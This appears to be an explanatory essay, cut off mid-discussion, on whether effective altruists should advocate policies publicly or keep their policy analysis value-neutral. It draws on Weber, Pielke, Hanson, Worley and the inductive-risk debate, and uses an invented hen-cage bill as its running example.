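# Should Effective Altruists Advocate Publicly or Keep Policy Discussion Value-Neutral?

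## What neutrality and advocacy mean in this dispute

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and the community of people who pursue it. It began with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The philosopher Peter Singer estimates that the movement's donors have since directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives (2026, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*). The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism says global health still gets more of the money than any work on artificial intelligence (eNCA, 2026, *Under fire over AI, effective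 altruism wants to tell its own story*). Animal welfare is another long-standing cause.

Effective altruists came to policy by asking the same questions about laws that they already asked about charities: how many people does this help, is anyone else working on it, would it happen anyway, and does it work when tested? Some laws do very well on these questions. In poor farming countries, many suicides involve swallowing pesticide, and the former diplomat Abi Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with helping to ban the products most often used. Such bans, which only governments can impose, cut suicides in Sri Lanka by about 70%. Olvera also lists campaigns to get lead out of paint and early funding for groups that want cities to allow more housing. The same reasoning later took many members into AI regulation, and by September 2026 the US Department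 of War was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

A researcher who knows a great deal about pesticides could tell legislators what to do, or only what would happen under each choice. The strictest norm, which the economist Robin Hanson has defended, is never to add your own values to a policy discussion. Under a looser norm, you may add them if you label them. Other effective altruists favour issue advocacy, which means publicly urging a particular policy without backing a party or candidate. Some would also back parties and candidates, since those are the people who pass the laws.

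### One report, written five ways

All four answers depend on the idea of a value judgement, which is a claim about what is good, bad or more important, rather than about what is or will be the case. A text is value-neutral if it contains facts, forecasts and options but no claim about which outcome is better. A text can fall at several points between a table of data and a campaign speech, and people who argue about "advocacy" often have different points in mind.

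Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to ban cages for laying hens, and a small effective altruist research group writes a report on it. (The group and all the figures are invented.)

In the barest version, the authors only report findings. The ban would move eight million hens from cages into barns by 2032. Hens in barns would spend more time dust-bathing and perching. Deaths from pecking would rise from 2% to 4% of the flock each year, and a dozen eggs would cost 30 cents more. The authors don't say whether this is a good trade, but they still have to choose their words carefully. The Breakthrough Institute's *Climate Scientists Must Not Act as Policy Advocates* quotes with approval the fisheries scientist Robert Lackey, who wants scientists to write "change", "increase" or "decrease" instead of "degradation" and "improvement". His rule would allow "dust-bathing would increase" but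 not "welfare would improve".

A list of options adds alternatives to the ban: bigger cages with perches, a subsidy for farmers who convert, a label on the egg box, or no new law. The authors work out the same kinds of consequences for each option and rank none of them. They still have to choose which options to include, and that choice can influence the vote, because a legislator who had never thought of the label may end up voting for it.

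Conditional advice has the form "if you want this outcome, this policy serves it best". Here the authors might write that if the aim is to get the most hens out of cages by 2032, the ban is the best policy, and that if the aim is to keep eggs as cheap as possible, the legislature should leave the law alone. This adds a ranking, but the ranking depends on an aim the authors have taken from someone else and haven't endorsed.

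Authors who recommend the ban drop the "if" and say that the legislature should pass it. They are themselves claiming that the gain to the hens is worth more expensive eggs and more pecking deaths, and that it is right to use the law to secure that gain. More data on hens would not establish either claim, though it might well change how confident a reader is in them.

The last version is an endorsement of a candidate. "Vote for Rivera, who will sign the ban" adds a forecast that Rivera will keep the promise and that the opponent would not have made it. The endorsement also covers everything else Rivera would do in office, on schools, taxes and policing, none of which the group has researched. And it takes a side in a contest for power, whereas the recommendation left legislators of every party free to vote for the ban.

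Writers who never add value judgments can give only the conditional advice, while those who just want such judgments labelled can also publish the recommendation under a heading such as "The authors' view".

### What Max Weber asked for

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). His 1917 essay *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* asked investigators and teachers to keep "unconditionally separate" their findings of fact and their own evaluations of those facts as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. His main reason was that the two are logically distinct. For example, evidence about whether a ban raises the price of eggs cannot settle whether the ban is worth the higher price. He also wanted politics kept out of the lecture hall because students had to attend to make a career and could not answer back, and because professors had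 no special qualification in ultimate values.

Weber thought a professor could and should speak up like any other citizen in the press, at public meetings and in associations, although people sometimes read him as demanding silence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007), he himself attacked his government's plans to annex Belgium and its unrestricted submarine warfare, campaigned for universal suffrage, and ran for parliament without success. He also did not object in principle to an author putting a finding and a value judgement on the same page, or even in the same sentence, provided the author did not deceive readers about which was which. This is very nearly the "label them" answer. Scholars could also study other people's values as facts, and could choose topics because they cared about them, so a group that studies hens because it is worried about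 them does not break Weber's rules.

Weber also left room for conditional advice. Saying that a ban is the only means of emptying the cages by 2032 restates the causal claim that nothing but a ban would empty them by then. A researcher could also tell the bill's sponsor that the aim was out of reach, would bring side effects the sponsor had not considered, or clashed with something else the sponsor valued. Strictly, though, such advice works only where the aim is unambiguous, and Weber noticed that people who start to discuss means usually discover that they had understood their shared aim differently. "Better lives for hens" seems to be an ambiguous aim of this kind, because the invented figures are evidence for the ban if it means more dust-bathing and evidence against the ban if it means fewer deaths.

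Weber was much harsher on two habits that pass for neutrality. One was "letting the facts speak for themselves". If the hen report opened with a photograph of a bird pecked to death and put the dust-bathing in an appendix, it would sway readers without containing a value judgement. Weber thought this legitimate in an election speech but abhorrent from a lecturer. He found openly passionate lecturers easier to tolerate because their audiences could hear the passion and allow for it. The other was treating the middle way as the objective one. Bigger cages are a compromise between a ban and no new law, but recommending them for that reason is as much a value judgement as recommending the ban.

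He also conceded that science can't decide whether teachers should keep their values to themselves, because that is itself a question of value. That seems right, and it applies to effective altruists too. Those who want them to leave their values out of policy discussion have to argue that doing so would do the most good, or that honesty requires it.

Philosophers of science also discuss the value-free ideal, the view that social and moral values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. The ideal applies before the group makes any recommendation, when it is deciding how much evidence it needs to write that pecking deaths would double. If the group's values influence that decision, it falls short of the ideal even if it labels every recommendation faithfully. Critics of the ideal appeal to inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim when the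 two errors do different harm.

### Roles and degrees

Weber was thinking mostly of professors and their students, while Roger Pielke, who studies science policy, was thinking of experts and governments. Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes four roles an expert can take, arranged in a two-by-two grid. One axis is about how science relates to society, and the other is about democracy. A reviewer in American Scientist explains that at one end of the democracy axis, experts put their knowledge at the service of competing interest groups, and at the other, they clarify the choices for whoever has to decide.

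The pure scientist does research and has no wish to engage with policy. In the hen case this would be a biologist who publishes a paper on bone fractures and never hears of the bill. Pielke doubts that anyone remains a pure scientist for long, since research funders expect the work to be relevant to something. The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions, such as how many more hens would die of pecking. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option, as the recommendation does. The honest broker tries to clarify the options, or add to them, and leaves the choice to others. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows you the available flights without telling you which to book.

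Pielke treats all four of these roles as legitimate, and he calls issue advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. He criticizes a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who presents advocacy as if it were pure science or science arbitration. Conditional advice can become stealth advocacy. A researcher who answers a committee's question about how to reach an aim it has named is an arbiter, and one who sets several aims side by side is close to a broker. But a report that contains only the sentence "if you care about suffering, pass the ban" is a recommendation to pass it, because hardly anyone will say that they don't care about suffering.

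Pielke also thinks that a single person can rarely be an arbiter or a broker on a heated issue, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so committees are better suited to these roles. The members of the invented research group probably agree with one another about hens, so their list of options would be more believable if an egg farmer had helped to draw it up. But Pielke thinks an honest broker may be unnecessary where advocacy groups between them already cover the available choices.

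He allows only these roles, but there is at least one other candidate. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* revives an idea of the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that all analysis serves some interests and not others. Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan" admits this, as an issue advocate would, but tries to help people solve the problem together instead of narrowing their choices. For example, a group could say openly that it is on the hens' side, then work with farmers to design a phase-in they can afford.

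In *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy*, the climate scientist Simon Donner places science and advocacy at opposite ends of a continuum rather than in separate categories. Donner says three things tend to increase as a speaker moves toward advocacy. The first is the influence of the speaker's worldview on the judgement. The second is uncertainty, because the judgement draws on additional models or steps of reasoning. To recommend the ban, for example, the group needs the biology of hens plus a model of egg prices, a guess about enforcement and some view of how much a hen's comfort is worth. The third is professional risk, because the public expects scientists to be objective. Scientists fear for their credibility, meaning how far an audience takes them to be competent and honest. Donner does not say where anyone ought to stand, only that it is wrong to take a position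 that other people have assigned to you or that you have chosen without reflection.

Placing science and advocacy on a continuum shows how early advocacy begins. Skeptical Science reports that the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt once presented an audience with several mild statements, such as that schools should teach global warming and that research funding should have a higher priority. He then pointed out that all of them were normative. By the same standard, "hen welfare deserves more study" is normative too, so it is no longer purely scientific.

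A single line from neutrality to advocacy doesn't show how controversial a recommendation is. Far more people will object to a recommendation to ban cages than to one to put a label on egg boxes. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) treats controversy as a separate variable. In one part of the experiment, a scientist called for either signs about hand-washing in restaurants or compulsory flu shots. Both are advocacy, but a test panel had rated the flu shots as much more controversial.

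### Four things called neutrality

So far this report has treated neutrality as a property of what somebody writes. People in this dispute also use the word for organisations, relations with political parties, and the choice of causes.

An organisation has institutional neutrality if its rule is to take no position as a body, whatever its members say for themselves. The hen group might adopt that rule while its director writes newspaper columns supporting the ban. Alternatively, the board might endorse the ban while the staff continue to publish only findings, without loaded words. Readers may then trust the findings less, but the text is as value-neutral as before. The question of institutional neutrality hardly arises for effective altruism as a whole because, as eNCA notes, the movement has no leader or spokesperson who could commit it to a position or to silence.

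A nonpartisan group backs no party or candidate, but it can campaign as hard as it likes for a particular policy, such as the ban. A bipartisan group works openly with supporters in both main parties, for example by finding the bill a sponsor in each. Neither term describes the staff's private opinions. In a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, 70% of effective altruists leaned left. An organisation with that membership can still act in a wholly nonpartisan way, though it may have trouble convincing people on the right that it does. A value-neutral text can also be used in a partisan way, as it would be if the group gave its bare findings only to Rivera's campaign a month before the election.

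The fourth sense is specific to effective altruism, whose members speak of "cause-neutrality". *Understanding cause-neutrality*, a working paper from the Centre for Effective Altruism's research team, found that people used the term for four different ideas. The most common was choosing between causes by impartial estimates of their impact. Some people instead meant uncertainty about which cause does more good, building up resources such as money that any cause could use, or spreading effort over several causes.

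A group that is cause-neutral in this sense might compare work on hens, malaria and AI, conclude that it can do the most for hens, and then campaign for both the ban and Rivera. A charity that would never consider any cause but hens is not cause-neutral, yet it could still write up the bare findings flawlessly. Cause-neutrality depends on value judgements that a value-neutral text would leave out. Comparing eight million hens freed from cages with a thousand children saved from malaria requires some view of how much a hen's suffering counts against a child's life. A White House memo attacked a judgement of this kind when it accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families".

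## The argument for leaving values out of policy discussion

Robin Hanson would rather keep comparisons like that one out of policy discussion. He has made the case in three blog posts, each defending a somewhat different habit that you could accept without the others. *Policy Tug-O-War* advises people who want better policy to work on questions the parties aren't already fighting over. *Skip Value Signals* (2018) asks writers to stop advertising their loyalties, and *Beware Value Talk* argues that people who care about good decisions should spend most of their time on facts.

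### Pulling the rope sideways

Hanson pictures every possible policy, including the current one, as a point in a space. Each thing a government could change is a dimension, so there are thousands or even millions of them. He says that a great many dimensions turned out to matter for human welfare on the many topics he has examined, and that knowing where left and right stand on a few big questions does little to help you find the best direction on the rest.

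Public debate uses only a few of these dimensions, such as the overall tax rate, the abortion rate, and the amount of regulation. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension could explain 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that members formed two separate clumps along it. He thinks the pattern comes from how people form coalitions and has little to do with policy itself. He compares public debate to a tug-of-war with a few ropes. If you join a team, your teammates will like you, but so many people are already pulling at both ends that you will hardly move the rope.

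So Hanson recommends pulling the rope sideways. On taxes, he would leave aside the overall rate and the share the rich pay, and ask whether to tax leisure as well as labour, whether to tax height, or whether this year's bill should depend on last year's income. Twelve years later, in *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, he suggests that a commentator who has never taken a position on military spending might argue for more navy relative to army, and that one who has never taken a position on immigration levels might propose a new way of choosing whom to admit.

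All of these are still recommendations. Someone who urges the government to buy more ships and fewer tanks is an issue advocate in Pielke's sense, and can campaign as loudly as they like. The tug-of-war argument is about which issues to pick, and gives no reason to stay neutral on them afterward. The pesticide bans that Olvera praises fit Hanson's advice rather well, since a party's identity is unlikely to depend on one brand of pesticide, but somebody still had to ask governments for the bans.

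### What 55% confidence is worth

Part of Hanson's case is about knowledge. On the main dimensions, he says, you should have little confidence that you know better than other people which way to pull. A little arithmetic helps to see how much this matters. Suppose that moving policy your way does an amount of good V if you are right, and an equal amount of harm if you are wrong. If p is the probability that you are right, the expected gain is

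pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V.

An advocate who is certain of being right expects a victory to produce V, while one with confidence p expects (2p − 1)V. That is four fifths of V at 90% confidence, half at 75%, and a tenth at 55%. An advocate who is 55% sure would therefore have to win ten campaigns to expect as much good as someone who is certain expects from one. At 50%, even a successful campaign has an expected value of zero.

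The same formula makes a case for research before advocacy. An advocate who studies the question and moves from 55% to 65% has tripled the expected value of winning, from 0.1V to 0.3V. Few campaigns could triple their chance of winning as cheaply. (The study might also move the advocate to 45%, in which case the thing to do is to stop, or to change sides.)

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that being wrong does as much harm as being right does good. If the harm is half the benefit, 55% confidence is worth 0.55V − 0.225V, or about a third of V. If the harm is twice the benefit, it is worth 0.55V − 0.90V, which is negative, and the advocate needs to be more than two-thirds sure before the campaign does any good in expectation. A trial that the legislature can end after a year probably belongs with the first case, and a law that nobody could undo with the second.

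In a talk summarised by the economics site Econlib, Hanson argued that people who disagree with your cause are usually more right than you think. *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, by the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, gives a reason for modesty about party politics in particular. Joshi takes nine claims, on matters such as abortion, carbon taxes, gun control and the minimum wage, that seem logically unconnected. Yet in a survey of 406 people, a single underlying factor explained 44.2% of the variation in their answers.

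Joshi worries about what a loyal partisan has to believe about the other side. On a hard physics quiz with two-option questions, physicists would agree on the right answers, while laypeople would guess and still get about half right. But if one party is right about all nine political claims, the other must get nearly all of them wrong, which is much worse than guessing. One core error can cause a string of mistakes on related questions, as when an engineer has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity. Joshi finds no plausible explanation for half the country being consistently wrong about unrelated questions, and concludes that partisans on both sides should hold their views less firmly.

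I would be a mistake to read this as a reason for everyone to settle at 55%.

Joshi's challenge applies to people who hold all of their party's positions, and he says its force depends on how unreliable they must think the other side is. It barely applies to someone who has spent ten years working on carbon taxes and disagrees with their own party on several other issues. For an opinion someone adopted along with a party, 55% confidence may be about right. Since most effective altruists lean left, many have some reason to check where their opinions came from.

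Hanson also thinks you are more likely to be right about a sideways move, because few people have considered it and good ideas are still left to find. If a wrong move does as much harm as a right one does good, acting at 80% confidence keeps 60% of the value of certainty, six times as much as acting at 55%. But few people will have looked for the move's flaws either. For example, economists have studied minimum wages for decades, while nobody has comparable evidence about a tax on height.

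### Whether sideways pulls are easier

To compare two campaigns you also need to know how far your effort would move each policy. Multiply the stakes by 2p − 1 and then by the share of the distance you could move things. Suppose a fight on a main dimension has stakes of 100, you are 55% sure of your side, and your work would move the outcome a thousandth of the way. That comes to 0.01. A sideways proposal with stakes of only 5, on which you are 80% sure and which you could move a fiftieth of the way, comes to 0.06. If nobody will listen to the sideways proposal, though, and you can move it only a thousandth of the way as well, it comes to 0.003, and you should have joined the tug-of-war. (All these numbers are invented.)

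The stakes in the main political disputes over "more or less" can be very large, as with how much a rich country spends on foreign aid or how many immigrants it admits. A reformer who works only within the existing totals gives up on changing them. The two sides may also be unequal, and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky has argued that one side of a contested issue can be badly short of resources.

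Hanson concedes that sideways proposals have trouble getting support or attention. He says most people who hear one will try to work out whether it is secretly for or against higher taxes, and will suspect the speaker of disloyalty if they can't tell. That is a serious problem for anyone who needs a majority in a legislature. He adds that you need both a position secure enough to let you say what you like and a relevant audience.

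Hanson's claim that few people will resist also seems too strong. Few voters have a view on ships and tanks, but generals do, and organised interests often care more about such details than about the party line. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing Hanson's metaphor, imagined a city divided over raising property tax, where somebody proposes putting the whole increase on land. Neither camp had thought of this, but the owners of empty lots downtown would try to stop it.

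A sideways issue may also become partisan. In *Nudging Polarization* (2023), Jeff Kaufman points out that ideas which start out neutral in the United States often end up belonging to one party. Covid vaccination became a liberal cause, but Kaufman thinks it could easily have become a conservative one if the Trump administration's vaccine programme had delivered just before the 2020 election. He would like the parties to fight over versions of a good idea instead of the idea itself. Liberals might have championed the new mRNA vaccines and conservatives the more traditional kind, and more people would have been vaccinated. Kaufman admits that nobody can arrange this, though advocates can help by pushing one version hard and leaving the others to their opponents. The Department of War's slogan against effective altruism suggests that AI regulation is no longer a sideways issue, if it ever was.

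Some LessWrong users tested the metaphor with an actual rope. Two teams of six held each other roughly still for five to ten seconds. When a thirteenth person joined the weaker team, it seemed to start winning. When the thirteenth person instead pulled sideways from the middle, the rope bent a little, and after a while the person gave up. The write-up, *Pulling the Rope Sideways*, records the joke that effective altruists should "just… pick a side", but concludes that pulling sideways had about the same overall effect as pulling in one of the usual directions.

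This quick test bears only on the metaphor. Twelve people who dig in their heels resist a pull in any direction because of the friction under their shoes. Hanson claims that people don't resist proposals on which they have no opinion, and you would have to test that on legislation. One participant in the discussion gave what may be a better reason for pulling sideways. When one party gets out its vote, the other works harder to do the same, which partly offsets any help you give to either side. No organisation stands ready to oppose a proposal about the balance between ships and tanks, though generals may oppose it once they hear of it.

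### Skipping the signals

A value signal is a remark you add to an argument to show your audience that you share their values. A paper on pecking deaths among hens might open with "as people who care deeply about animals", which has no bearing on how many hens die.

On 5 May 2018 Hanson ran two Twitter polls about arguments for purely factual claims on policy-relevant topics. One asked people whose values an author would have to affirm before they would engage with such an argument. The other asked whose values they would have to affirm, as writers, to get readers to engage. People answered that they needed no signal as readers, but expected their own readers to want proof that the author shared the values of the reader's political faction. Hanson concludes that if the same people answered both polls, they believe themselves to be hypocrites.

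A reader of the post objected that people who answered Robin Hanson's polls might think they are less biased than most people. Some of them would be right, and thinking so isn't hypocritical. They are probably unusual readers, so both of their answers could be accurate. The polls also recorded what people thought they would do, which may differ from what they do when they come across an article by a political opponent.

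Hanson recommends leaving the signals out. If someone then accuses you of holding the opposite values, you calmly point out that you neither said nor implied any such thing, and you make sure your later behaviour fits. This gets easier as more people do it. When nearly everyone who cares about hens says so, a paper that doesn't say so looks as if the egg industry wrote it. If half of them stopped, readers could infer very little from the omission. The first people to stop therefore risk the most, and Hanson says he is in a good position to be one of them because he is a tenured professor who needs little grant money. A junior researcher at a small charity is in a worse position. Hanson expects the norm to spread only to particular intellectual communities.

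His polls were about factual claims, and the advice suits those best. A report that recommends the cage ban depends on the view that better lives for hens are worth higher egg prices. Leaving out that view hides a premise rather than removing a signal, and makes it harder for readers who reject the premise to find where they disagree with the report.

### Whether facts matter more than values

Hanson argues more broadly in *Beware Value Talk* that facts usually matter far more to decisions than values do. He invites readers to review their last ten decisions, and expects that in most cases they knew roughly what they wanted but struggled to find out how to get it. Elsewhere he has said that the best analysis gives over 90% of its attention to facts, whether the decision is for a family or a nation. He thinks people who are unsure what they value learn more by trying things than by talking.

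Yet on politics, religion and charity, people seem to talk mostly about values, and they keep returning to the same ones even though their values rarely change. Hanson argues that this talk instead serves to show listeners whose side we are on and which norms we would support. He says a taste for value talk is a bad sign if you want colleagues who care about better decisions. He is glad to be an economist because economists share a standard measure of value, which leaves them free to argue about facts, though the measure itself has values built in.

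The ten-decision exercise works less well for policy. One commenter on the post objected that in politics, what "we" want includes what is good for other people, which we can't find out by experiment. You can try a new job for a month to see how you feel, but you can't find out how a hen feels that way. Two legislators who accept every figure in the invented report on cages could still vote differently.

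Effective altruists choose between causes, so they face value questions with unusually large consequences. Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) observes in *Doing Good Effectively is Unusual* that caring impartially about the general good requires openness to the possibility that shrimp welfare matters more than saving a human life. Facts about shrimp nervous systems would help with that question but wouldn't settle it, and the answer could redirect a whole budget. Hanson's rule seems about right for choosing between two bed net designs, but wrong for choosing between bed nets and shrimp welfare.

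Hanson's posts are also in some tension with what he used to tell his students. He began his health economics course each year with data which, he said, showed that learning data would not change their opinions on health policy, because values almost entirely determine most such opinions. If so, a writer who leaves out values omits the part that might have changed somebody's mind. The economist Bryan Caplan, a friend of Hanson's, disputed the summary on Econlib (2007). Caplan reported that Hanson himself admitted that many studies find that people's factual beliefs correlate with their policy views. The subtler finding was that once you know someone's core values, their factual beliefs don't help you predict their policy views any better.

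Caplan's explanation is that facts can change values. A course in health economics, for example, can undermine a student's belief that you shouldn't put a price on human life. This partly supports Hanson's position, because it means a value-neutral text can change what readers value without making any value judgements. But it also means that values are less fixed than Hanson supposes, and that discussing them may be less of a waste of time.

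Recent work in decision theory supports the same conclusion. Free information is known never to lower what an ideally rational person can expect to achieve, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem for people who refine their values. It also shows that when both sides in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, refine their values, the game typically becomes one from which both can gain. The hen group and the egg farmers might find, for instance, that the group cares most about suffering and the farmers about sudden costs, and settle on a slow phase-in with calmer breeds. Hanson could accept the theorem and reply that most discussion of values doesn't refine them, but the theorem still counts against a rule of never discussing values at all.

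### Hanson as a moralist

Hanson's own writing is not especially neutral. Caplan has long criticised his "dealism", roughly the view that an adviser should help people make deals that get them what they want, and leave morality out of it. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2015) that Hanson is a poor dealmaker, since he publicises views most people find abhorrent and keeps telling them they are hypocrites. But Caplan thinks Hanson excels as a moralist, because he makes original moral arguments, such as one for freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, is honest well past the point of prudence, and has probably changed the moral convictions of hundreds of people.

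One of them, Fabio Rojas, replied that he used to think it reprehensible to bet on terrorist attacks and other violence. After hearing Hanson and reading his work on betting markets, which can produce less biased information, he came to think such bets permissible and even praiseworthy. Hanson's arguments changed his values, which is evidence against the claim that talking about values achieves little.

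A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum has complained that Hanson keeps out of elections and most big policy fights but still gives opinions on political correctness in universities, sexual inequality and race reparations. Hanson might answer that it is possible to discuss reparations without taking a side in the main dispute. In his post on polarisation, he suggests that someone with no position on how much to compensate for past racism could argue for cash reparations over affirmative action. If readers see even that argument as part of the culture war, staying out of partisan disputes is harder than it looks.

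Another of his examples is replacing prison with fines, torture or exile. The parties may have no settled position on this, but anyone who thinks torture is wrong will object to it however cheap it is. Hanson grants that sideways arguments usually appeal to one shared value, efficiency, and thinks this does little harm because no coalition wants to oppose efficiency openly. That is true enough of ships and tanks, but proposing torture raises a disagreement about values, even if it isn't one between the parties.

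### Whether the movement should be neutral about ends

Gordon Seidoh Worley, a member of the movement, would take neutrality much further than Hanson. *EA is Insufficiently Value Neutral in Practice* proposes that effective altruism should help people on any side pursue whatever they value, rather than keep out of politics as some members want. Worley had asked on the Forum how to give effectively to support abortion rights in the United States, and the question caused an argument, while a question of the same form about a more popular cause did not. Worley thinks people might also reasonably want to be more effective at converting others to Christianity to save them from hell, building a communist utopia, or improving the human genome by selective breeding.

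Worley's main reason is that we could be wrong about what is good, and even about what "good" means. Another is that effective altruists already tolerate large disagreements. Worley would spend a billion dollars entirely on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), but gets along with people who would spend it on malaria or animals. Worley sees people who use the same methods as the real allies, whatever their causes. Worley compares this to a strong commitment to free speech, under which you may oppose a cause but should help its supporters make the best case for it.

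The best-known reply in the thread came from a commenter the others call Richard. He wrote that strict value neutrality means not caring about the difference between good and evil, and that altruism needs ends that are genuinely good. He asked whether Worley would want to ally with "Effective Nazism". Richard is very probably Chappell, who used the same phrase under his full name in January 2024 to argue that effective altruism can't be a value-neutral method.

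Worley answered yes, for the sake of consistency, since anyone's judgement about good and evil could be mistaken. Richard replied that considering a view is very different from allying with it. If you would ally with any view at all, there is no point in thinking about which views are right. And if some philosophical premises lead to the conclusion that Nazism may be acceptable, you should doubt the premises, because you have much better reason to believe that genocide is wrong. This seems to me a decisive objection to the alliance, but it mostly doesn't affect Worley's milder proposal that people should help one another state their best case.

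Another commenter proposed that if you would rather give a million dollars to a cause than burn the money, you should be happy to share a movement with that cause and help it become more effective. For this commenter, the arts and a local church pass that test, but Nazis don't.

Worley objected that the test ignores scale and opportunity cost. In Worley's view, so many future lives are at stake that money spent on anything except existential risk is about equally wasted, which makes funding breast cancer research almost as bad as funding the Nazis. But the test already accounts for opportunity cost. Neither option lets the money go to existential risk, so the only question is whether funding the cause is better than burning the money. Funding breast cancer research plainly is, even for someone who thinks it a poor use of a million dollars. Worley's objection equates missing a chance to do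 good with doing harm.

Another weakness of the test is that people with different values get different answers. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights would each rather burn the million than give it to the other side. On contested policy, the movement can't use the test to decide whom to admit until it has decided whose values to apply.

MacAskill (2019), in *Defining Effective Altruism*, includes some values in his definition. He rejects letting each person supply their own view of the good, because white supremacists could then count as effective altruists. He also rejects a definition tied to one precise theory, since members disagree about what makes an outcome good. As a compromise, he tentatively assumes that doing good means promoting wellbeing and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. This leaves out people who think their compatriots matter more than foreigners, and people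 who value art or biodiversity for its own sake. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5% wanted the definition to include these assumptions and 25% did not.

The definition in MacAskill's chapter *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) is neutral in one respect, because it presents effective altruism as a project and does not claim that anyone is obliged to join it or to give up any particular share of their income. Seventy percent of the leaders in the same survey preferred a definition without such moral claims.

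A movement with these commitments can still publish value-neutral reports, so Hanson's advice about writing holds even though Worley's proposal fails. The million-dollar test is also useful here, because a neutral adviser often works for people with other aims. Most legislators think their compatriots matter more than foreigners. Effective altruists who tell these legislators how to cut deaths from air pollution at home are serving a narrower aim than their own, but should still prefer that the legislators succeed. If the same legislators asked for the cheapest way to export the pollution to a poorer country, the advisers would have good reason to refuse, even if the memo itself were value-neutral.

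## Whether policy analysis can be free of values

A memo can leave out every recommendation and still depend on its authors' values, because somebody has to decide that the evidence for each finding is good enough. The value-free ideal is a rule for that decision. Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) gives an exact version: scientists should not base the justification of their findings on non-epistemic values, such as moral or political ones. (Epistemic values concern knowledge itself, like accuracy and reliability, and scientists may use those freely.)

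Under this rule, pity is an acceptable reason for the hen group to refuse to run cruel experiments, but not to treat a weak study as strong.

Betz supports the value-free ideal for democratic reasons. Political decisions draw on scientific findings, so if those findings already contain the scientists' moral views, a few unelected experts will partly decide society's goals.

### How sure is sure enough

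The classic argument that scientists can't meet this standard comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner thought the usual objections to it were weak. Scientists do choose topics because of their values, but a defender can reply that the choice comes before the science. They are also biased, which a defender can call a fault they should correct.

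Rudner's own argument is about the science itself. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question. Rudner would want a lot of evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the claim that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever thought about it in those terms.

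A little algebra shows how much evidence a decision needs. Suppose a regulator is considering a ban on a chemical that causes cancer with probability p. Let c1 be the cost of acting needlessly, by banning a harmless chemical, and c2 the cost of failing to act, by leaving a carcinogen on sale. The ban has an expected cost of (1 − p)c1, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pc2. The ban is therefore better when

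pc2 > (1 − p)c1, which is the same as p > c1/(c1 + c2).

If missing a carcinogen is nine times as bad as a needless ban, the regulator should act as soon as the probability that the substance is carcinogenic passes 10%. If a needless ban is nine times as bad as missing a carcinogen, the regulator should wait for 90%. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms, and it is 50% when they are equal.

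Two regulators who weighed false positives and false negatives in these opposite ways would disagree about every chemical with a 10% to 90% probability of being carcinogenic, even if they agreed about all the evidence. If each published only a verdict, "carcinogenic" or "not shown to be carcinogenic", readers would mistake their disagreement for a scientific dispute.

Scientists often avoid choosing a threshold by using a conventional one. In a test at the 5% level, a chemical with no effect will still appear to have one about one time in twenty. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's concession that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. A conventional threshold also applies the same tolerance for false alarms to tests of drugs and tests of belt buckles.

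### Leaving the costs to someone else

The formula suggests a reply to Rudner. Since the evidence determines p and values determine c1 and c2, scientists could report p and let the regulator supply the costs. Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) takes roughly this position. It denies Rudner's starting premise that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. The hen group could report a 70% chance that pecking deaths would double, without accepting or rejecting that hypothesis.

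The reply is also attractive in practice because many people use the same finding. A farmer choosing a breed, an insurer and a legislature all face different consequences if the figure for pecking deaths is wrong, so no single threshold would suit them all.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is p. This isn't very convincing as a point of logic, because a person can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But a published probability is a statement that other people will act on, and it can be wrong. If the regulator's threshold is 10%, it doesn't matter whether the scientist writes 60% or 70%, but a scientist who can't decide between 8% and 12% in effect chooses the policy by picking one.

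The format governments want for advice makes it harder to keep values out. Suppose an agency's template allows only "likely", meaning above two-thirds, and "about as likely as not". An adviser whose estimate runs from 60% to 70% has to choose one, and will probably consider which mistake would be worse. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* accepts critics' objections to Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion with a more general premise about the form in which scientists must communicate their results.

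In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas answers Jeffrey differently. She argues that any probability a regulator receives already depends on value judgements, because scientists risk error many times while producing it. Her main example is dioxin, a pollutant that causes cancer in laboratory animals. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave female rats one of three doses, or none, for two years. Pathologists then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours.

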